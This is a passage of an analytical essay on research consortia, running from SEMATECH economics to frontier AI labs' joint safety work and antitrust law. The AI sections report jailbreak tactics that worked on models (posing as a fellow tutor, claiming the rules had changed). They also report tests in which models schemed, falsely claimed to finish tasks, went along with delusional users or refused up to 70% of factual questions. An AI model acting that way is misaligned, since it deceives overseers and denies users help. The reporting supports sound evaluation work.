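| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 7.58 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 7.58 | 8.13 |

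The threshold of 1/2 comes from the term (2β − 1)x₂ in the output formula. Firm 2's research hurts firm 1 by making firm 2 a tougher competitor, but it also lowers firm 1's costs. These two effects cancel out at β = 1/2. Above that, a firm's research helps its rival on balance. A firm acting alone ignores this benefit and does too little research, while firms deciding jointly take it into account. Below 1/2, research mostly takes sales from the rival. Firms deciding jointly account for that loss and do less research, so customers get less of the product at a higher price.

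Cooperation raises each firm's profit by nearly 3% in both the 0.2 and the 0.8 case. Rivals therefore have a reason to cooperate whether or not this leads to more research, so their enthusiasm for a consortium is not evidence that the public will benefit.

The model also shows why firms should cooperate on research but not on output. If the firms in the 0.8 case also set their output jointly, they do more research (1.41 each), but total output drops to 6.27. When they cooperate only on research, they do 1.22 each, which is still only about a third of the 3.78 that would be best for firms and customers together, assuming unit costs start high enough to allow such a large cut.

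### Applying the model to safety methods

In a correction with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) observed that precompetitive, generic research tends to spill over more than work on a specific application. A published test for pedestrian detectors is an extreme case, because rivals can use it the day it appears. Its β is probably well above 1/2, which suggests that carmakers acting alone would develop too few such tests and that a joint budget would help. A test that a company keeps secret, or that only its own engineers know how to run, spills over much less.

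A consortium can also raise β by making members share their results. With complete sharing, β is 1. If each firm still decides for itself how much to contribute, research in the example falls to 0.63 per firm, because each firm prefers to rely on the other's research. If they set their contributions jointly, it rises to 1.43. A consortium agreement that requires members to share results but lets them choose how much to contribute could therefore reduce research. SEMATECH's compulsory dues dealt with this problem for financial contributions, but it is harder to write a contract that ensures companies send their best people.

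The two economists admit that their model ignores "many crucial aspects" of research. In the model, research only lowers costs, and this limitation matters particularly for safety. A shared test can make a safety case cheaper, but it can also reveal a fault that is expensive to fix, so a company might prefer not to have the test.

Accidents also affect whether cooperation increases safety research. If one company's crash turns the public against all self-driving cars, each company's safety research protects its rivals even when none of its methods leak. Cooperation could then increase that research even when β is below 1/2. But if customers just switch to a rival after a crash, each company gains by being safer than the others, and a joint budget could weaken that incentive. Both effects probably occur after a real accident, and it is hard to predict which will matter more.

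Liability could also either encourage or discourage safety research. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to do safety research on its own. But if courts accept the industry's shared method as proof of reasonable care, the company has less reason to look for dangers that the method misses. The model also includes only the interests of firms and their customers, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a pedestrian hit by a car.

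### What happened to members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members bind themselves to spend more on research that benefits everyone, so their research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating each other's work, so their research spending should fall. For example, if 14 companies would each have spent $1 million evaluating the same machine, and SEMATECH instead evaluates it once for $1 million and shares the results, total spending falls by $13 million.

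Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. All were companies whose main business was semiconductors, and they included six of the 14 members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After controlling for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, and each firm's age and previous year's spending, they concluded that members spent about 1.4% of sales less on research than they would have without joining. The reduction was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending, and Irwin and Klenow took it as support for the sharing hypothesis.

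Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the data in 2003 and could not reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the figures for research relative to sales with those for research relative to assets. It also apparently misplaced a decimal point, giving a reduction of 0.01 percentage points as 1.04. With these errors corrected, SEMATECH appeared to lower members' research by about 1.5% of sales when large firms were given more weight, and by almost nothing when all firms were weighted equally. Flamm and Wang also found that 12 of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. They extended the data to 1998 and added 46 firms, but the estimates became even less certain. These problems make the $300 million figure much less reliable than it looks, though Flamm and Wang still thought that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending somewhat.

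Even a well-established fall in members' research spending could have more than one cause. Members may have stopped duplicating one another's work, which would benefit everyone. But in the d'Aspremont-Jacquemin model, spending also falls when spillovers are small and rivals agree to compete less hard, and this harms customers. Flamm and Wang add that shared research can make a company's own projects more worthwhile. If two companies split the cost of the preliminary work, each may fund a product it could not otherwise have afforded. An overall fall in spending could hide some of this extra research.

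Avoiding duplicate work is also less clearly a benefit in safety work. Companies that share a flawed test will all miss the same faults, while separately developed tests may catch different ones. It would make sense for companies to share the expensive parts, such as test data and measuring tools, and still pay for some independent checks.

### Evidence from Japanese consortia

SEMATECH is a single case, but Branstetter and Sakakibara compared about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992 in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* The two counted the patents members took out in each consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar firms outside it. In their strictest comparison, membership raised patenting by about 5%.

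Consortia did better when their research was more basic and when their members already worked on similar technologies, and so could learn more from one another. They seemed to do worse when members sold competing products, but this result disappeared in the strictest tests. Budget size made little measurable difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design may matter more than its funding, though they concede that their spending data were imprecise. Confiance.ai, whose member companies share technical problems but few customers, fits the conditions associated with success better than KI Absicherung, a group of rival sensor makers.

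Members' patenting also rose sharply after many consortia had officially ended. Before 1990, patents from the joint research often belonged to the consortium, so members had a reason to hold back a good idea until they could patent it themselves. Members of an assurance consortium could do the same if its agreement leaves inventors too few rights to their work.

These findings apply only partly to assurance. A patent lets its owner exclude others, but a test method is most useful when everyone adopts it, so patent counts would miss much of what an assurance consortium achieves. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that companies in consortia often spent more on research, the opposite of the SEMATECH estimate. One possible reason is that the Japanese government chose companies for their complementary skills.

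### Subsidy, credit and small firms

Irwin and Klenow argue that under the sharing hypothesis the government has no reason to pay, because companies that save money by cooperating will do so anyway. The magazine Reason used their paper in *No Thanks For Sharing* to attack GAO's favourable verdict on SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang reply that research can be worth more to society than to the companies doing it even when rivals learn nothing from it, since a company can rarely charge each customer the full value of an improvement. That makes a subsidy defensible in principle, but nobody has measured whether SEMATECH's benefits to the public exceeded $850 million.

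Government money may have mattered most at the start. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion at which Moore spoke, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government. He said its involvement made most companies feel they had to join. This is an argument for start-up funding with an end date. GAO complained in 1992 that nobody had set criteria for stopping the payments, and suggested reducing the government's share each year as one option.

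American chipmakers regained market share, and Moore gave SEMATECH part of the credit. He added that Intel alone was by then paying more tax every quarter than the government had ever put into the consortium. But Intel might have done nearly as well without SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow point to a weaker dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. The industry's profits had also started to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH had produced much.

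Most small companies did not join SEMATECH. The minimum payment would have taken 2% of sales from a firm with $50 million in sales, while the cap limited a firm with $3 billion in sales to 0.5%. Cypress Semiconductor said it could not afford the dues or spare its best engineers for a year or more. GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member chipmakers, and most gave cost as their main reason for not joining. Their companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, although five of the ten executives thought SEMATECH was helping the US industry at least moderately. SEMATECH also excluded foreign-owned firms in its early years, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese chipmaker with operations in the United States (Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC according to Flamm and Wang).

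Members initially had a one-year exclusive right to buy equipment developed with SEMATECH's help. After protests from suppliers and non-members, SEMATECH replaced this in 1991 with a right to order and receive the equipment first. Such privileges give companies a reason to pay their dues instead of waiting for free results. They would be harder to justify for a safety test, because one company's accident can harm the others. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership with access to parts of the programme. Four of the non-members said that information about the research, or access to seminars and technical papers, would help them most.

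## Joint safety work among frontier AI labs

The Frontier Model Forum is the main joint body of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), compared with roughly $200 million a year for SEMATECH. Any of the Forum's members could afford much more, so the budget probably reflects their wish for a place to compare notes rather than a laboratory.

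Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI and all start-ups are not members. Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the directors hold policy or public-affairs posts. The Forum calls itself industry-supported and lists no government among its funders.

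### Mostly descriptions of current practice

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. Seven of these came out in 2026. They cover subjects including cyber risks, monitoring models' written reasoning, security for AI agents, and testing in several languages. The table sorts the Forum's main outputs by what a lab outside the group could do with them.

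| Output | Date | Use to another lab |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports on managing severe risks | April 2025 – February 2026 | Comparing its own practice with the members' |
| Reporting tiers for biological safety tests | March 2025 | Deciding which results to publish |
| Information-sharing agreement | March 2025 | None, unless the members let it in |
| Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum's research fund supported | By December 2025 | Running the test and comparing scores |
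| Datasets on requests with both harmless and harmful uses | By February 2026 | None so far, because they are unpublished |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | November 2026 | Rating attacks on its own models |

The technical reports deal with frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written plans for handling the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how such a plan works. The company names a risk, such as advanced cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold. The threshold might be that a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help. The company then tests each new model and adds safeguards if the model reaches the threshold.

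All six members of the Forum have published a framework that covers cyberattacks, but these frameworks depend on tests of a model's capabilities, and the Forum's reports do not prescribe a test. The Forum describes *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as a "snapshot of current practices" across the field. Two months later, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), it said its members were still developing standardised ways of assessing capabilities. Two labs could follow both reports closely and still disagree about whether the same model had crossed a threshold. Carmakers have much the same problem with ISO/PAS 8800.

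The Forum also credits itself with a key role in pioneering these frameworks. That overstates its role, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each published one in 2023 and the Forum published its first brief on their components in November 2024. It probably did help the members' plans converge. In May 2025, for example, it described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities should trigger further checks.

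The members sort information into three reporting tiers: what everyone may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what stays inside the company. They do this because the results of biological safety tests can reassure the public but can also show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. KI Absicherung's consortium agreement graded its results in a similar way, mainly to protect commercial interests. Here the reason is partly security, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a particular refusal to publish is for security or commercial reasons.

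### What the members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year working out its scope (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It covers flaws in models, including jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent); threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities, for instance in biological weapons or hacking.

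Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no quantities and did not say whether anyone had disclosed a capability of an unreleased model. It also reported no example of a lab fixing a fault because a rival had warned it, which would be the best evidence that the agreement works.

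The members have also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" requests, which a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might phrase identically, and to build datasets for testing how models respond. Rivals could share datasets like these as an assurance method, but the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to release. In the economists' terms from the previous section, the research spills over fully to five rivals but to no one else. Labs outside the group, some with much smaller safety teams, may need the datasets more. The Forum planned to start sharing information with some non-members, beginning with other frontier companies.

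Antitrust law also restricts the exchange. According to Just Security, Meserole told Congress that the members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's clearest attempt at a shared method came in November 2026 with *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which presents a way to rate how dangerous a successful jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank software flaws.

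An assessor scores the jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The four scores together determine its tier. For example, one jailbreak might take an expert an hour and get the model to explain a well-known software flaw, while another might be a paragraph that anyone can paste in to get working attack code. Each would be one successful attack in a simple count, but the second should rank far higher on the new scale, and the lab would fix it first.

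Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale, which it was developing with partners in Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme. The Forum's version may well be based on that draft, since Anthropic contributed to both, but the Forum does not mention the draft.

Version 1.0 is a proposal, open for public comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Pathologists in the kidney study often disagreed, even though they were examining physical tissue. Raw agreement can also be misleading. If two teams each rate 90% of jailbreaks as minor, they will agree on 82% of cases even if they assign the ratings at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The Forum would have to show agreement well above that level, preferably on the serious cases.

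### Paying others to build the tests

The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023. The Forum's four founding companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a private donor, contributed a total of $12 million. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that had run it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

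One grantee, SecureBio, produced the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. If a model gets half the questions right, its score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so small differences between labs' models mean little. The test measures only a model's advice, and someone would need more than advice to make a dangerous virus. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in December 2025 these were still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

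The labs paid an outside group to build the virology test, which is more useful to an outsider than any of the technical reports. The direct competitors in Majewski's study often outsourced work too. Outsourcing suits assurance fairly well because a lab has less chance to shape a test that an outside group writes.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two of the Forum's members each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. This was similar to the swap of tissue slides that Merck and Novartis never carried out, except that each lab used its own tests.

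OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which any paying developer can use. Both labs switched off some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. Neither lab got access to unreleased models, and OpenAI does not mention any public funding. Neither lab had to give the other its tests, though sending test questions through a rival's API exposes them to the rival.

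OpenAI looked at four kinds of behaviour.

| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Obeying the deploying company's instructions over the user's | Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 at protecting a secret password; the Claude models were slightly ahead of o3 when instructions conflicted |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini did better than the Claude models overall |
| Answering factual questions without looking anything up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more false statements |
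| Scheming, meaning covert action against instructions, or lying about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; there was almost no difference between the companies |

The results on factual questions show why the labs would need an agreed scoring rule. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on one of the tests, but that the Claude models answered far less often. Suppose, for illustration, that one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, the cautious model scores 15 − 15*k* and the other scores 50 − 50*k*. The cautious model scores higher if *k* is greater than 1 and lower if *k* is less than 1. A hospital and a quiz app would choose different values of *k*, and the two companies evidently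 chose different values too.

To test for scheming, OpenAI used 13 artificial situations that it had developed with Apollo Research, a testing organisation. In one, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times and averaged the rates of scheming. A model that schemes 65% of the time in one situation and never in the other 12 has the same 5% average as a model that schemes 5% of the time in all 13, so OpenAI also counted how many situations produced no scheming.

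In a small jailbreak test, each model had to act as a maths tutor and not give away full solutions, while the user tried to talk it out of this. Far-fetched stories mostly failed. The most effective prompt, a calm claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, worked on all but one model. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, but they were vulnerable to different attacks. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as an urgent exam, but tended to accept a claim that the rules had changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. Valeo's retrained networks in KI Absicherung had differed in much the same way. A single joint score for jailbreak resistance would have hidden which attack each lab needed to work on.

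### How far to trust the comparison

OpenAI warns against sweeping claims based on these results. Its tests of conflicting instructions reused attacks that had been found by searching for weaknesses in particular models, mostly OpenAI's own. Claude's good results there may partly reflect that nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. The automatic grader made mistakes too. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models looked worse than o3, but they were level once OpenAI accounted for the grader's errors.

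Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned and considered o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, Anthropic also found that both its own Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to go along with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations.

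OpenAI writes that Anthropic's results mostly matched what OpenAI had already found and was working on. It valued the confirmation and welcomed scenarios outside its usual range, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic got an outside measurement of how often its models refuse to answer, which OpenAI highlighted. Each lab had used its existing in-house tools, and OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make such exchanges easier. It suggested that government institutes could help with this. A stricter check on the methods would be for both labs to run the same test on the same model and compare the results.

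The results were also out of date when OpenAI published its findings on August 27, because it had released GPT-5 earlier that month. The arrangement was fragile too. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

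Anthropic went on to test models from a wider range of rivals. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations from that summer that looked for harmful behaviour in 14 models acting as agents, eight of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This was Anthropic's own research. A company can do such work without a consortium if it has access to its rivals' models, but it then chooses all the tests, and readers have to trust it not to favour its own products. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. Anyone can run Petri, so it may contribute more to shared methods than the joint exercise did.

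### AILuminate: one examiner for everyone

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, runs the test itself, which avoids the problem of labs marking each other's work. Its AILuminate benchmark tests a system with prompts that invite harmful answers. An automatic evaluator judges the responses, and MLCommons grades the system by comparing its results with those of a reference system.

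MLCommons later added a measure of jailbreaks. It records how safely a system handles ordinary prompts, then attacks it and measures again, and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. MLCommons tested 39 models, with attacks in text and in text combined with images, and none did as well under attack as on its ordinary safety rating. The size of the gap is informative, but it can mislead a buyer who looks at it alone. A system that falls from 98% safe answers to 90% has a bigger gap than one that falls from 70% to 68%, but it is still much the safer choice.

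In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers the text-only attacks, no system earned the top grade, "Excellent". Three were graded "Very Good", which MLCommons explains as somewhat better than the reference system. MLCommons compares one AI system with another, whereas safe.trAIn used a human driver as its standard. A good grade therefore shows that a system is better than the reference, but not that either is safe enough for a given use. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one, grades would fall even if the graded systems stayed the same.

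The automatic evaluator also introduces errors, which matter most when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Here are the results it would produce for two systems that each answer 10,000 prompts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 100 | 50 |
| Unsafe answers caught | 90 | 45 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 99 | 99.5 |
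| Total flagged | 189 | 144.5 |

System A is twice as unsafe as System B, but the results show it as only about 1.3 times as unsafe. More than half of the answers the evaluator flags are false alarms. To correct for this, people would have to check a sample of the flagged answers, as well as some unflagged ones to see what the evaluator missed. OpenAI's trouble with its own grader suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

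MLCommons tested publicly available systems, so no lab had to give access to an unreleased model. It also removed the systems' names from the v0.5 results. This was reasonable for an early version whose scores might change, but without names, a hospital can't use the results to buy the safest system, and a rival or regulator can't follow up a poor result.

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons uses the word "standard" loosely, as DIN and VDE did for their specifications. It has tried to connect its benchmark with a formal standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which is an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. Its white paper maps the benchmark results onto ISO/IEC 42001 and lists the documents an auditor would need (MLCommons), so a company could use its score as evidence in an audit. But MLCommons drew this connection itself, and it does not make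 the benchmark part of the ISO standard.

### The government's consortium

In February 2024 the Forum became a founding member of a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency. Members took part under cooperative research and development agreements, which allow a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not to pay its partners. Public support was therefore only in kind, unlike in KI Absicherung, and companies that pay for their own staff's time are likely to send fewer people.

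In June 2025 the government turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of the Forum's publications up to July 2026 was written jointly with the consortium. The Forum's visible dealings with NIST were mostly comments that any organisation could submit. In September 2025 it commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI, and in March 2026 it answered CAISI's questions about the security of AI agents.

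NIST's website also carries material from the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Labs share information voluntarily, with each other or with governments, and can do so before anything has gone wrong. Incident reports normally go one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. Incident response means containing the damage. These distinctions would be useful to anyone drafting a reporting rule, but hosting the material does not mean that NIST has adopted the brief. The Forum's annual report and 2026 progress update do not name any standard or law that cites the Forum's work.

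By autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

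## The planned frontier standards body and the antitrust dispute

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum mostly describes what its members already do, but the Authority would set rules for them. Competition law applies when rivals agree on rules, so the plan has become part of a wider dispute over how closely AI companies may cooperate on safety.

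### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two.

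According to press reports cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Authority would decide how labs must test a model before releasing it, how they must report safety incidents, and what an outside auditor needs to become certified. The companies have not explained what it could do to a member that released a model that had failed the tests.

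The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies were going ahead alone and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had considered several well-known people for chief executive. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Authority had opened or drafted a rule.

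Losing federal oversight is a significant change because FINRA depends on it. By law, almost every US firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business. A lab that left the Authority, however, could carry on as before unless its customers or insurers objected.

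Federal oversight also gives a self-regulator some protection from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled for a securities dealer after the New York Stock Exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to him without giving him a hearing. The Exchange was a recognised self-regulator, but antitrust law applied because no federal agency could review that decision. By the same reasoning, antitrust law would apply to everything a purely private Authority did.

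### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump met AI executives at the White House and published a set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, since both sources describe the same occasion and the same six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

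The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also accepted outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it.

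The document had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the following dates after the companies met with its AI task force (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company has to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
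| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, and the board meeting is only a goal. The dates still make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor.

The accord is a set of promises six companies made to the government, while the Authority is a separate project that three companies are planning without the government. Both deal with auditing, but the accord's signatories have to hire auditors by the end of December, probably before the Authority can certify any. Each signatory also writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed OpenAI's rules without being able to tell whether Google's were stricter. The Authority could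 later replace the six sets of rules with one, but by then each company will have an auditor and rules that it may not want to change.

The accord's signatories also differ from the Frontier Model Forum's members. Microsoft and Amazon are in the Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed it but are not in the Forum.

### Three agreements that the law treats differently

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, explains that a plaintiff challenging a private standard has to show that the group behind it has the power to restrict output or charge monopoly prices, and that the standard actually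 limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has that power, so cases against one mostly depend on how it behaved.

The debate about AI often merges three kinds of agreement that carry very different legal risks. The examples here are invented.

| Agreement | Example | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test method | Two labs use the same virus-research questions, and each decides alone what to do about the score | Rule of reason; very likely lawful |
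| Setting a release standard | Members agree not to release a model that scores above a limit | Rule of reason; depends on the evidence for the limit and on who wrote it |
| Slowing development | Members agree not to train a larger model before July | High risk of being illegal, even with a safety motive |

### Sharing test methods

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to such projects, which can include testing and the exchange of research information. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement also face lower damages. If they lose an antitrust suit over the project, they owe legal costs and the plaintiff's actual loss, rather than the usual three times that loss. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint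 production.

This limits damages but does not grant immunity. It does not cover most restrictions on members' other research, or exchanges of price or cost information that the research does not reasonably need. Labs could therefore register a project to develop a jailbreak test, but the registration would not cover a promise to train smaller models.

Since 2004, standards organisations have had similar protection if their procedures are open and balanced and provide due process and a right of appeal. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part. The Authority would have to show that its procedures meet these conditions, which would be difficult if its three founders made all the decisions.

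The European Union has a more mechanical rule, renewed in 2023, that exempts joint research by competitors from the ban on restrictive agreements if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25%. The partners must normally have full access to the final results, and they may not stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project ends. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together could well exceed 25%, depending on how a regulator defines the market. Their project would then lose the automatic exemption, but it wouldn't become illegal. The companies would have to assess its effects themselves, and a shared test that leaves each company free to act on the result might not restrict competition at all.

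### Setting release standards

Hovenkamp thinks a properly constructed standards organisation is the better approach for AI, because legislation is slow and has to satisfy too many interest groups, while US courts have long tolerated private standards. His main example is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued the National Sanitation Foundation, a private body, for refusing to approve its design. The court sided with the foundation. Manufacturers could learn from its standards in advance what they had to build, and states could use the standards in their own safety rules. To win, the manufacturer would have had to show that the foundation discriminated against it relative to its competitors, or that the whole arrangement was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

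The other two cases he uses show how members can abuse a standards body. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel conduit, the tubes that protect electric cables, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit at the 1980 annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel conduit makers could be liable, even though many state and local governments adopted the code as law. After the association reversed its decision, the use of plastic conduit grew rapidly.

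*Hydrolevel* concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the relevant committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society about a rival's design, and the committee's chairman helped produce an answer that made the design look unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the answer to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved or benefited from their actions.

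These rulings give the Authority a reason to bring in outsiders. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release, for example, might be a sensible precaution against dangerous models, but it would rule out open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The three founders mainly sell access to models on servers that they or their partners control. A court would want to see who proposed the rule, what evidence supported it, and whether open-weight developers had a fair chance to object. If the founders' own staff had written it in private, the process would look much like the vote on plastic conduit.

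Even a neutral rule can favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue from a lab that earns $10 billion a year and 25% from a start-up that earns $20 million. SEMATECH's minimum dues had a similar effect on small chipmakers. This is a good reason to exempt models that are clearly too weak to cause severe harm, but it doesn't make the rule unlawful, and a start-up's model can be as dangerous as anyone else's.

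European guidelines create a problem for the FINRA model in particular. The Commission normally finds that a standard does not restrict competition if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. A self-regulator exists to make its members comply, so the Authority could not count on meeting the last condition. It could still defend a binding rule in Europe by showing that the rule's benefits outweigh the harm.

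### Agreeing to slow development

Hovenkamp is much more doubtful about a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, one that is not part of a wider joint project. He argues that companies would choose the most profitable pace rather than the one best for society. The economists' model in the section on SEMATECH supports his suspicion, because rivals that set their research budgets together can profit from doing less research. But the model leaves out harm to outsiders, who could be better off with less research if a faster race makes a catastrophe more likely.

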